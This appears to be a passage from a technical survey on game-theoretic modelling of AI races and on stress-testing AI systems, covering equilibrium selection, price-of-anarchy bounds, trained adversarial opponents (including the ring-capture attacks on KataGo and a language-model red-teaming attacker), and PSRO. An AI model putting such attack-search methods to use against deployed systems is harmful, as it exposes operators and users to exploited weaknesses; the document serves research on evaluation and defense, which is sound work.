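The choice of solution method can change advice about AI policy. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) finds a Nash equilibrium of a race to build the first powerful AI. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a similar race in which developers imitate successful rivals.

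In Armstrong and colleagues' model, $n$ teams each have a random capability between 0 and $M$ and choose a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI then works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams also have a level of *enmity* $e$, from 0, when a team does not mind who succeeds, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

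Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount $\delta$ raises its chance of winning by $\delta/M$. Winning instead of losing is worth $e$ times the safety level, so the team gains $\delta/M$ times that amount. It also has a $1/n$ chance of winning anyway, in which case the cut has only made a disaster more likely, at a cost of $\delta/n$. The gain and the cost balance when

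$$\text{safety level} = \frac{M}{en}, \qquad \Pr(\text{disaster}) = 1 - \frac{M}{en},$$

or at full safety if $M$ is at least $en$. More teams and more enmity both raise the danger. So does information. With two teams, full enmity and $M = 2$, the probability of disaster is zero when no team knows any capability, 33 percent when each knows only its own, and 42 percent when all capabilities are public. A team that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners.

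In Han and colleagues' model, developers choose between safe and unsafe development over many rounds. Unsafe developers move $v$ times as fast but have a probability $p$ of a setback that wipes out their gains. When the final prize matters much more than income along the way, the average payoffs per round are roughly as follows, with the payoff from a race between two safe developers set to 1.

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
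|---|---|---|
| Payoff from safe development | 1 | 0 |
| Payoff from unsafe development | $2v(1-p)$ | $v(1-p)$ |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if $p > 1 - 1/v$. Han and colleagues show that imitation favors safe development only if safety is risk-dominant, which requires $p > 1 - 1/(3v)$. The payoffs also imply an intermediate threshold, $1 - 1/(2v)$, above which a developer with a safe rival does better by staying safe, so universal safety becomes an equilibrium. For $v = 1.5$, the thresholds divide the possible risks into four ranges.

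| Probability of a setback | Pure equilibria | Better for developers | Favored by imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | All unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 67% | All unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |
| 67% to 78% | All safe, all unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | All safe, all unsafe | Safe | Safe |

Han and colleagues recommend regulating unsafe development when the probability of a setback is between 33 and 78 percent, where imitation leads to an outcome that is worse for the developers. They consider regulation unnecessary above 78 percent. Treating the equilibria differently would change this advice. At 70 percent, someone who trusted payoff dominance would expect developers to coordinate on safety without regulation. At 80 percent, someone who worried about every equilibrium would still want to intervene, because a lone safe developer in an unsafe industry loses the race and gets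 almost nothing. Between 33 and 67 percent, the recommendation is the same under all these approaches, because the only equilibrium is unsafe.

Han and colleagues' advice against regulation below 33 percent depends on measuring welfare as the developers' average payoff. If a setback also hurt the public, unsafe development could be worse for society even though it is better for the developers.

The two models broadly agree that more competitors make a race more dangerous. Han and colleagues find that adding developers widens the range in which developers would be better off safe but imitation leads them to be unsafe, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe racer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra teams always add to the danger when capabilities are unknown or public. But when teams know only their own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger if capability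 matters enough, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win a larger race.

An experiment with people gives some reason to doubt both approaches. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 participants play a version of Han and colleagues' race in pairs, with a maximum setback risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. If players could only choose between always playing safe and always playing unsafe, all-safe and all-unsafe play would both be equilibria for a maximum risk between about 51 and 92 percent, and the risk-dominant choice would change from unsafe to safe at about 66 percent. Yet participants chose the unsafe option about equally often at 60 and 90 percent. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so, although this finding comes from an exploratory analysis.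 Races lasted only nine rounds on average, so the experiment does not show where experienced players would settle.

The participants' habit of responding to each other also changes the equilibria. When Fernández Domingos and Han added strategies that copy the opponent's last move, the unsafe equilibrium at 90 percent disappeared. In the only remaining equilibrium, players start safe and then copy.

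### Information in a race where firms can react

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, called for slower development of the most capable AI. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) responds with a model of when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. The firms can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible.

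Of the two behaviors, only constant racing is an equilibrium when the hazard from racing is low, and only lasting restraint is when the hazard is high. In between, both are equilibria. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, this middle range covers hazard rates from 0.5 to 1. Strictly inside this range, both firms would prefer restraint, but a firm that slows down alone gives up its lead to a rival that keeps racing.

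The model also reverses Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion about information. If firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, a firm that breaks an informal agreement can build a larger lead before its rival notices. At intermediate hazard levels, restraint may therefore be possible only if rivals notice soon enough. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose a safety level once, so knowing about a rival helps them decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see, so the chance of being seen deters them from breaking the agreement. So whether to recommend transparency depends on whether developers can react to one another in time.

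### Reporting all the equilibria

A modeler who has no good reason to select one equilibrium can report the harm in all of them. For the invented game, the range is 0 to 20 percent, which is as wide as the range over all possible behavior. This range is still useful because it shows that a single number would depend more on the selection rule than on the game. The same issue arises with pricing programs, which can have both low-price and high-price equilibria.

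A range can also be more informative about a policy than about the current situation. Suppose a regulator fines an agent $t$ each time it plays Fast. If the regulator trusts payoff dominance, no fine is necessary. Cautious becomes risk-dominant once $t$ exceeds 0.5, because Fast then earns less than 2 against an opponent that chooses at random. Only a fine above 2 removes the Fast equilibrium, and it makes Cautious the best choice whatever the other agent does. With a fine of 2.1, the regulator can predict an accident rate of zero without a theory of equilibrium selection, provided that the agents respond to their payoffs.

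Listing every equilibrium is rarely possible in larger games, but sometimes a proof can cover them all. Fudenberg and Koh bound the probability of disaster by any given date over all *subgame-perfect equilibria*, in which no firm could gain by changing its strategy after any history of play. They first show that a firm can guarantee itself a certain payoff by pausing at the right moments, since its rival also wants to avoid a disaster. Each firm must get at least this payoff in any equilibrium, so the risk of disaster cannot be high enough to push the firms' average profits below it. The bound holds if the firms start level with each other at the safety threshold and discount future profits enough, and if safety advances at more than half the maximum speed of development.

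### Bounding the worst case with smoothness

The *price of anarchy* is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost of any strategy profile, so an upper bound on it applies to every equilibrium. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) identifies a type of proof whose bounds also apply to many agents that never reach an equilibrium.

Let $C_i(s)$ be the cost to agent $i$ in profile $s$, and let $C(s)$ be the sum over all agents. A game is $(\lambda, \mu)$-*smooth* if, for every two profiles $s$ and $s^*$,

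$$\sum_i C_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) \;\le\; \lambda\, C(s^*) + \mu\, C(s).$$

On the left, each agent in turn switches alone from $s$ to its part of $s^*$. Smoothness limits how costly those switches can be, and so how much harm the agents' choices can do to one another. Now let $s$ be an equilibrium and $s^*$ the cheapest profile. No agent can lower its cost by switching, so

$$C(s) = \sum_i C_i(s) \;\le\; \sum_i C_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) \;\le\; \lambda\, C(s^*) + \mu\, C(s).$$

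If $\mu$ is less than 1, rearranging gives $C(s) \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}\, C(s^*)$.

The standard example is a *congestion game*, in which agents choose resources such as roads or servers, and the cost of using a resource depends on how many agents use it. Suppose the cost is affine, which means that it has the form $ax + b$ for $x$ users, with $a$ and $b$ at least zero. If a resource has $z$ users in $s$ and $y$ users in $s^*$, an agent that switches to it alone will find at most $z + 1$ users there, and $y$ agents make that switch. Their combined cost is at most $y\,(a(z+1) + b)$. For all nonnegative whole numbers,

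$$y(z+1) \;\le\; \tfrac{5}{3}\,y^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}\,z^2.$$

Applying this to every resource and summing shows that the game is $(\tfrac53, \tfrac13)$-smooth. The total cost of the worst equilibrium is therefore at most $\frac{5/3}{1 - 1/3} = \frac52$ times the optimum.

A small case reaches this limit. Three AI agents share six servers, and the delay on each server equals its number of users.

| Agent | Two-server option | Three-server option |
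|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1, B1 | A2, A3, B2 |
| 2 | A2, B2 | A3, A1, B3 |
| 3 | A3, B3 | A1, A2, B1 |

If all three agents take the two-server option, no server has more than one user and each agent's delay is 2. If all take the three-server option, every A server has two users and every B server has one, so each agent's delay is $2 + 2 + 1 = 5$. An agent that switches alone to the two-server option would share an A server with both of the others and a B server with one, for a delay of $3 + 2 = 5$, so it gains nothing. Both profiles are equilibria, but delays in the second are two and a half times as long. A modeler could not say which would occur, but could guarantee that no equilibrium is worse than the second.

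The same bound covers agents that are still learning. The proof uses the equilibrium assumption only to say that an agent's cost is no higher than it would have been with its part of $s^*$. Many simple learning algorithms guarantee something similar over time. Their *average regret* vanishes, meaning that after enough rounds $T$, an agent's average cost is at most slightly higher than that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight:

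$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_i(s^t) \;\le\; \min_{s_i'} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_i(s_i', s_{-i}^t) + \text{a term that goes to zero}.$$

Summing this over the agents and applying smoothness in every round gives the same factor of $\frac52$ for the average cost, plus an error that goes to zero as $T$ grows. The bound holds even if the agents' choices cycle forever. The modeler needs to know only that each agent's average regret becomes small, not which learning algorithm the agent uses.

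The guarantee also weakens gradually if agents make persistent errors. If each agent's cost is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ above what the agent could achieve by switching, Roughgarden's theorem gives a factor of $\frac{5(1+\varepsilon)}{2-\varepsilon}$ for affine congestion games with $\varepsilon$ below 2. For errors of 10 percent, the factor is about 2.9.

Some bounds on equilibria do not extend to learning agents. For example, if each agent uses exactly one resource, all agents have the same options and costs are affine, the total cost of any equilibrium without randomization is at most $\frac43$ times the optimum. The proofs use more of the equilibrium assumption than a smoothness argument can, and the factor is higher even for some equilibria in which agents randomize.

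Other games are not smooth. In Roughgarden's example, agents build a network by choosing their own links, and everyone's cost is infinite if the network splits into separate parts. One agent's switch can cause such a split, so no finite $\lambda$ and $\mu$ satisfy the smoothness condition. A simulation in which a single agent can cause a catastrophe may have the same problem.

Smoothness bounds also apply only to the agents' own total cost, which may leave out the harm that matters. In the invented game, an agent that always plays Fast gets a payoff of at least 2, so agents with vanishing regret will earn, on average, at least half of what two Cautious agents would. This guarantee still holds when both agents always play Fast and the accident rate is 20 percent.

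## Training an opponent to find weaknesses

The methods so far take background behavior from rules, recordings or a menu of strategies, so they miss dangerous strategies that nobody wrote or recorded. To search for such strategies, a modeler can freeze the system under test so that it stops learning, train a second agent against it by trial and error, and measure how much that agent gains. The trained agent, called a *learned best response*, approximates the true best response to the frozen system.

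Suppose that, in the game with Cautious and Fast agents, this kind of search finds a third strategy, Exploit, which takes advantage of careful partners. The table shows the row agent's payoff, with the accident rate in parentheses.

| Row agent | Against Cautious | Against Fast | Against Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 (0%) | 0 (10%) | −1 (30%) |
| Fast | 3 (10%) | 2 (20%) | 1 (40%) |
| Exploit | 5 (30%) | 1 (40%) | 0 (50%) |

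Mutual caution is no longer an equilibrium. Either of two Cautious agents can earn 5 instead of 4 by switching to Exploit, so each has a regret of 1. If one of them switches, the accident rate rises from zero to 30 percent. Exploit earns one point more than Cautious whatever the other agent does, so no equilibrium of the larger game includes Cautious. A modeler who had used payoff dominance to predict an accident rate of zero would have to withdraw the prediction. Two Fast agents are still in equilibrium, since switching to Exploit would cut an agent's payoff from 2 to 1.

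### How the training works

Freezing the system under test simplifies the problem. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) points out that once one agent's strategy is fixed, the other faces an ordinary single-agent task, so standard trial-and-error methods apply. The frozen system is then part of the environment. If it kept learning, the opponent's task would keep changing during training. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) describes a related difficulty for a learner that can't observe its opponent's actions. Such a learner can't distinguish the rules of the environment from the opponent's current behavior.

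Many of these searches use a *policy-gradient method*. The opponent $b_\theta$ is a neural network with parameters $\theta$ that assigns a probability to each action $a$ after an observation $o$. In the simplest version, the training program adjusts the parameters after each game:

$$\theta \;\leftarrow\; \theta + \eta\, G \sum_{(o,a)} \nabla_\theta \log b_\theta(a \mid o).$$

The sum covers the opponent's own actions, $G$ is how much better the game went than expected, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The update makes actions more likely if the game went better than expected and less likely if it went worse. When training ends, the modeler holds the opponent fixed too and measures its average payoff in fresh games, because the best scores seen during training may be partly due to luck.

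### Exploitability and its lower bound

*Exploitability* is how much a best-responding opponent can gain against a given strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, let $u(b,\pi)$ be the payoff to an opponent $b$ that plays against the frozen strategy $\pi$, and let $v$ be what the opponent would earn if both sides played equilibrium strategies. For any trained opponent $\hat b$,

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_b u(b,\pi) - v \;\ge\; u(\hat b,\pi) - v.$$

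The inequality holds because no opponent can score more than the best possible opponent. Suppose a program plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. The best opponent always plays paper and earns 0.25 per round on average. Since the equilibrium value is zero, the program's exploitability is 0.25. If training had produced an opponent that always plays rock, that opponent would have broken even, and the modeler would have recorded an exploitability of zero.

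Outside zero-sum games, an agent's payoff may differ between equilibria, so researchers can instead measure how much an agent gains by changing strategy. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) estimates this gain for large groups. All agents start with the same strategy, one switches to a trained best response, and the estimate is the change in that agent's payoff. In the invented game, the estimate for a pair of Cautious agents is $5 - 4 = 1$ if the search for a best response finds Exploit. A search that tried only Fast would find no gain.

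The same reasoning applies to harm. The accident rate with a trained opponent, $H(\pi,\hat b)$, is a lower bound on the worst-case rate, $\max_b H(\pi,b)$. Finding an opponent that produces a high accident rate therefore proves a weakness, up to sampling error in the final games, and anyone can run that opponent again to check the result. If the search fails, a different method or more training might still find such an opponent.

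Timbers and colleagues attacked players whose exploitability they could calculate exactly, to measure how much a search can miss. In liar's dice and a miniature poker game, their neural-network opponents found between 86 and 97 percent of the available gain. They then attacked three very simple players in a much larger poker game. The search found 99 percent of the available gain against a player that acts at random, but only 69 percent against one that always calls. An older method built specifically for poker found 65 percent against the random player and 99 percent against the caller.

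Their chess results were worse. They attacked successive versions of a program modeled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. Their opponent beat a version from early in training but none of the later ones. Even the final program had weaknesses, since at full strength it couldn't beat the standard chess engine Stockfish above its fifth difficulty level. Timbers and colleagues think their opponent failed against the later versions because it never won. If every game ends in a loss, the opponent learns little about which actions were better.

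In games such as chess, where the result is a win, loss or draw, a strong program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that resigns on the first move, because a best response beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues suggest also considering how hard the exploit is to learn, for example how much training it takes.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The best-known trained opponents attack programs that play Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) targeted KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. This is a different team from the one that studied spoofing. KataGo learned by self-play. It can also search ahead before each move, and the number of *visits* measures how much it searches. Wang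 and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits per move it is already much stronger than the best human players.

The attacker could run KataGo's neural network on any position but couldn't see its internal parameters, and it could make only legal moves. It learned from games against frozen copies of KataGo, using data from its own turns. It first faced early, weak versions of KataGo so that it wouldn't lose every game at the start, then moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

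The first attacker won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 percent as much computing power as KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the computer scoring rules favored the attacker. Wang and colleagues then added a hand-written rule against passing too soon, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

They trained a second attacker against the patched program. It learned to let KataGo build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then capture it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent until shortly before the capture. The attacker won all 1,048 games when the patched program played without search and 95.7 percent of 1,052 games when the program used 4,096 visits. Against the original KataGo with 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a high-end home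 computer, the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games. Its training used about 14 percent as much computing power as KataGo's.

Both attackers play Go poorly enough to lose to human amateurs, but each is good at causing one kind of mistake in KataGo. A tournament among strong programs might therefore never have revealed the problem. Many players had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier use of either exploit.

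### Three defenses

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions where the ring trap was under way. By May 2023, the old attacker lost all 50 test games against a new version of KataGo using only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new versions, and it won 47 percent of games against one using 4,096 visits per move, still by capturing rings.

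In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defense, after KataGo had trained for longer, and two others. In one, they alternated nine times between training a defender against the latest attacker and training an attacker against the latest defender. In the other, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's architecture caused its weaknesses. They then trained new attackers against all three.

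| Defense | Visits per move by the defended program | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on trap positions | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on trap positions, later version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacker in the first row used an entirely new trick and 6 percent as much computing power as the program it beat. The other attackers all captured rings, and a human defender would easily handle the differences in the rings' shapes and positions. The attacker with the 81 percent win rate used less than 5 percent as much computing power as its target, but it won only 4 percent of games once the target had 4,096 visits.

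The nine-round experiment shows why a defender's record against past attackers is weak evidence of safety. With at least a modest amount of search, each defender usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones. A developer who tested the final defender against those attackers would have seen it lose a few percent of games, but new attackers trained against it won far more often.

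Failed attacks were misleading too, because they could make a vulnerable defender look robust. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did rather badly against their own defenders, but the ninth attacker, which trained for longer, beat all of those defenders. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had become stuck during training.

The defenses did make attacks harder, and protecting a program against one fixed attacker took little computing power. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attackers might eventually produce a robust program. In their experiment, the attackers used 18 times as much computing power as the defensive training, so producing such a collection would require ways to find attacks with less computing power. They also suggest training the program from the start with a wider range of opponents, the subject of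 the section on populations.

### Better measurements since 2025

A modeler can judge a search by trying it on games where the exact answer can be calculated. Until recently, these games were very small. The miniature poker game that most studies used has 936 distinct situations in which a player may have to act. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, released software that calculates exact exploitability for five games with about 6 million to 27 million such situations. The five include versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. The calculation takes less than two minutes on ordinary hardware.

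They used it to compare seven ways of training players, in 7,000 runs. Many researchers had believed that general-purpose policy-gradient methods fail in games with hidden information, and had developed specialized methods based on game theory. None of the four specialized methods outperformed the three general ones, and most did clearly worse. The general methods worked best with a stronger incentive to act randomly than popular software libraries use by default, which may help explain these methods' poor reputation.

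Rudolph and colleagues warn against treating the question as settled. Four of their five games are similar, they tested only one version of each specialized method, and every run stopped after 10 million steps. They also measured how exploitable the trained players are, which doesn't establish which method is best at training an attacker. But the sensitivity to settings is a reason to be cautious about any failed attack that used the default settings.

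*How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (Naboulsi, 2026) simulates takeover auctions in which two bidders have imperfect information about a company's value. Naboulsi first checked the learned best response against an exact calculation in a small auction, then used it in an auction too large for exact calculation. In the large auction, the trained bidders' estimated exploitability fell to the smallest amount the method could detect, below that of a naive bidder that doesn't lower its bids to allow for the risk of overpaying. Including the naive bidder helps test the search, because a search that misses an obvious weakness can't be trusted. Naboulsi reports the result as a lower bound, not as proof of an equilibrium.

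Running several different searches also helps, because each can fail in a different way. *Mean-Field Diffuser* trains three best responses with different methods and starting points and keeps the most successful. MADRID, a method in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), searches for difficult situations instead of difficult opponents and doesn't require training an opponent.

A falling estimate is harder to interpret. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained opponents against successive versions of Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game liar's poker. The opponents won about 1 unit per round against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones. Solly may have lost most of its weaknesses, or the remaining ones may have become harder for the same search to find. The results can't separate these explanations because the opponents' winnings are only a lower bound on what the best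 possible opponent would win, and that bound can fall while the true value stays the same.

Trained attackers still find weaknesses in players designed to resist them. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an attacker eventually won more than half its games against players from every training method compared, including methods that train against many opponents. Players trained against many opponents were mostly harder to exploit than a player trained for a single-player task, but none was close to an equilibrium.

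### Opponents that seek profit and opponents that seek harm

Go is zero-sum, so an opponent trained to win behaves the same as one trained to make its rival lose. Most settings that matter for safety are not zero-sum, so the modeler has to choose the opponent's objective. A *self-interested* opponent maximizes its own payoff, $u(b,\pi)$, while a *harm-seeking* opponent maximizes the harm measure, $H(\pi,b)$, even if this lowers its own payoff.

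| System under test | Self-interested opponent | Accident rate | Harm-seeking opponent | Accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Exploit | 30% | Exploit | 30% |
| Fast | Fast | 20% | Exploit | 40% |

The Fast system has fewer accidents than the Cautious one when the opponent is self-interested, because exploiting the Fast system doesn't raise the opponent's score. A harm-seeking opponent reverses this ranking, because it gives up a point to cause more accidents with the Fast system.

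Self-interested opponents are suited to predicting what happens when competitors are good at finding profit. Byrd's trading agent, which learned to spoof without being told to, was one such opponent. Self-interested opponents also make the deviation tests of empirical game-theoretic analysis stricter, because a proposed equilibrium must survive a trained strategy as well as those already in the analysis. But they are of little use for studying sabotage. A self-interested opponent of the Fast system, for example, would never show that a 40 percent accident rate is possible.

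Harm-seeking opponents suit claims about the worst case. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), for example, the attacker wins a simulated drive if the car crashes, hits something or leaves the road, and the defender wins if the car completes its route. Neither kind of opponent shows how often a failure would occur, because training doesn't reveal how common such opponents are.

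Modelers can mix the two aims by accident. Naboulsi scored each bidder by its profit minus its rival's to make exact calculations possible. This gives a bidder a reason to hurt its rival even when doing so lowers its own profit, which changes the equilibrium. Naboulsi therefore went back to each bidder's own profit for the economic conclusions.

A harm-seeking opponent can also be too destructive to teach the modeler much. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, observe that in a cooperative task such an opponent simply wrecks the task, and no strategy of the system under test can do well. They propose a restriction, which for the harm measure would be

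$$\max_b \; H(\pi,b) \quad \text{subject to} \quad b \in BR(\pi') \text{ for some } \pi'.$$

The opponent must be a best response to some partner $\pi'$, though not necessarily to the system under test. To enforce this, Lauffer and colleagues train the opponent to maximize its own payoff with a separate practice partner. They train that partner to steer the opponent toward behavior that works badly with the system under test, and discard the partner after training.

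Exploit passes this test because it is the best response to a Cautious partner. An agent that has learned to expect caution can therefore have a 40 percent accident rate with a Fast system without any malice. Crashing on purpose would fail the test because it loses 10 points whatever the partner does. The car that pulls over to the left for an emergency vehicle would pass, since pulling left is right when other cars do the same. The restriction is sensible for finding clashes between reasonable agents, but a modeler worried about vandals should leave it out.

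### Whether trained opponents are realistic

Discovering an attack is the hardest part, and only one person has to do it. In the Go experiments, an expert player on Wang and colleagues' team learned the ring strategy from the attacker's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Other people have since used the strategy against several other leading programs. These results partly answer a developer who might object that nobody will play thousands of games against a product to discover a bizarre strategy that fails against everyone else.

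The computer attacker also beat two other superhuman programs that it had never trained against, but much less often, winning 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. A developer who keeps a system private and limits how often outsiders can test it may therefore face less danger than the attacker's win rates against the program it trained on suggest.

Tseng and colleagues propose measuring robustness partly by how much computing power it takes to train a successful attacker, and partly by whether the system makes losing mistakes that a human wouldn't. A tester can support a safety claim such as "We found no attacker using 5 percent of the computing power used to train the system," and a reader can judge whether real adversaries are likely to use more. The claim still depends on how good the search was.

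The objection is strongest when the opponent exploits the simulator. In Timbers and colleagues' Go experiment, the trained opponent won because the software counted stones that human players would have agreed to remove. The weakness was real under the software's rules, but it would not have made the program lose a game against people. A modeler can reduce the problem by limiting what the opponent may do. For example, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained to test and strengthen its language models. The attacker receives no reward for attacks that go beyond what a realistic adversary could control.

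An estimate of how often accidents happen has to account for how rare Exploit agents are. If one partner in a hundred plays Exploit and the rest are Cautious, a Cautious system has an accident rate of 0.3 percent, compared with 30 percent against the trained opponent. But the 0.3 percent figure assumes the share of Exploit agents stays at one in a hundred. They earn more than the Cautious agents in this population, so their share could grow.

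## Building the strategy set by repeated best responses

A trained opponent shows how one agent could take advantage of a fixed system. If its strategy is profitable, other agents may adopt it too, and a different strategy may then become the best response. The *double oracle* algorithm solves an empirical game over the current set of strategies, expands the set with a best response to the solution, and repeats until no agent can gain by switching. The modeler therefore doesn't need to list every strategy in advance.

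McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced the algorithm in 2003 for two-player games. An "oracle" here is any procedure that returns a best response. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, generalized it as *Policy-Space Response Oracles* (PSRO). In PSRO each new strategy is a neural network trained by trial and error, and the modeler may choose to respond to something other than an equilibrium. The same pseudocode covers both:

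```
X_i ← starting strategies, for each agent i
repeat:
    simulate the missing profiles and fill in the payoff table
    σ ← solve(table)                  # double oracle: a Nash equilibrium
    for each agent i:
        b_i ← best_response(σ_-i)     # PSRO: a trained network
        g_i ← u_i(b_i, σ_-i) − u_i(σ)
    if every g_i ≤ ε: stop and return σ
    add each b_i to X_i
```

The number $g_i$ is agent $i$'s regret, so the algorithm stops at an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. In large games, researchers often run PSRO for a fixed number of rounds instead.

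Here is the run for the game with Cautious, Fast and Exploit, starting with only Cautious and using exact best responses.

| Round | Strategies in the table | Equilibrium | Payoff to each agent | Accident rate | Best response | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cautious | Both Cautious | 4 | 0% | Exploit, earning 5 | 1 |
| 2 | Cautious, Exploit | Both Exploit | 0 | 50% | Fast, earning 1 | 1 |
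| 3 | Cautious, Exploit, Fast | Both Fast | 2 | 20% | Fast, earning 2 | 0 |

In round 1, Exploit earns 5 against a Cautious partner, Cautious earns 4 and Fast earns 3, so the algorithm adds Exploit. In round 2, Exploit dominates Cautious, so both agents choose it. Against an Exploit partner, Fast earns 1, Exploit 0 and Cautious −1, so the algorithm adds Fast. In round 3, Exploit still dominates Cautious. Once Cautious is eliminated, Fast dominates Exploit, earning 2 rather than 1 against a Fast partner and 1 rather than 0 against an Exploit partner. Both agents therefore play Fast. Neither can gain by switching, so the algorithm stops, with an accident rate of 20 percent.

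A modeler who stopped after round 1 would have reported no accidents, and one who stopped after round 2 would have reported an accident rate two and a half times too high. Regret was 1 in both rounds, so neither modeler could have inferred the size or direction of the error from it.

### What convergence guarantees

Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, explain why double oracle must end. If every best response is already in the table, no agent can gain by switching, because the current solution is an equilibrium of that table. Otherwise, at least one agent's set grows, and this can't continue forever because a finite game has finitely many pure strategies. Once it stops, no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching to any strategy in the game, including those the algorithm never simulated. This guarantee is much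 stronger than testing only the deviations that the modeler listed, but it requires exact best responses and payoffs.

The algorithm is guaranteed to find an equilibrium, but it may not find dangerous strategies along the way. If it had started from Fast, it would have stopped immediately at the same equilibrium without discovering Exploit.

Double oracle can also take a very long time to reach an equilibrium. Zhang and Sandholm note that it usually needs only tens or hundreds of rounds, even in games far too large to enumerate, but they construct simple games where it is impractically slow. In one, two players each name a whole number. The higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both to name the highest number allowed. But the best response to any lower number is the next one up, so the algorithm climbs one number at a time. If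 the players enter their numbers as 20 binary digits, there are about a million strategies, and a search from a random start takes more than 300,000 rounds on average. If both players start at zero, each best response gains exactly 2 points until the search reaches the highest number, so regret does not fall along the way.

### Approximate responses and early stopping

If a trained response always comes within $\delta$ of the best possible payoff, the true regret when PSRO stops is at most $\varepsilon + \delta$. But nobody knows $\delta$ for a neural network in a large game.

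If training misses a best response, PSRO can report that it has converged when its accident rate is too low or too high. If training against Cautious fails to find Exploit, PSRO stops in round 1 and reports an accident rate of zero. If training finds Exploit but then misses Fast, PSRO stops in round 2 and reports 50 percent.

Stopping early is risky even when every response is exact. In *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, McAleer, Lanier and colleagues (2024) give an example in which the players' total regret rises from 2 to 4 after a round of double oracle. They propose an "anytime" version, which chooses for each player the mixture of its known strategies that does best against an opponent free to use any strategy in the game. With this version, total regret in the same example falls to 4/3, and with exact calculations it never rises from one round to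 the next. This makes stopping early less risky for payoffs in a two-player zero-sum game, but harm can still rise, as it did in round 2 of the invented game.

### Which mixture to respond to

The `solve` step in the pseudocode determines what the next strategy trains against, and therefore which strategies the search finds. Responding to a Nash equilibrium gives double oracle. Responding to an equal mixture of all the strategies found so far gives an older method called *fictitious play*. Responding only to the latest strategy is a form of self-play, which in rock-paper-scissors cycles through the same three moves forever.

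The choice of mixture matters even in the invented game. After round 1, the table contains Cautious and Exploit. Against an equal mixture of the two, Exploit earns 2.5 and Fast earns 2, so the search returns Exploit again and adds no new strategy. Fast is the best response only when Exploit makes up more than two-thirds of the mixture.

The Nash rule is faster here, but Lanctot and colleagues argue that responses to an equilibrium can overfit, working against that equilibrium's strategies and failing against others. To counter this, they gave every known strategy at least a small probability. They tested a parallel version of PSRO with this rule in a laser-tag game. When paired with a partner from another training run, agents that had simply learned side by side lost 34 percent of their score on the smallest map and 72 percent on the largest. Agents trained with the parallel version of PSRO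 lost 5.5 and 15 percent.

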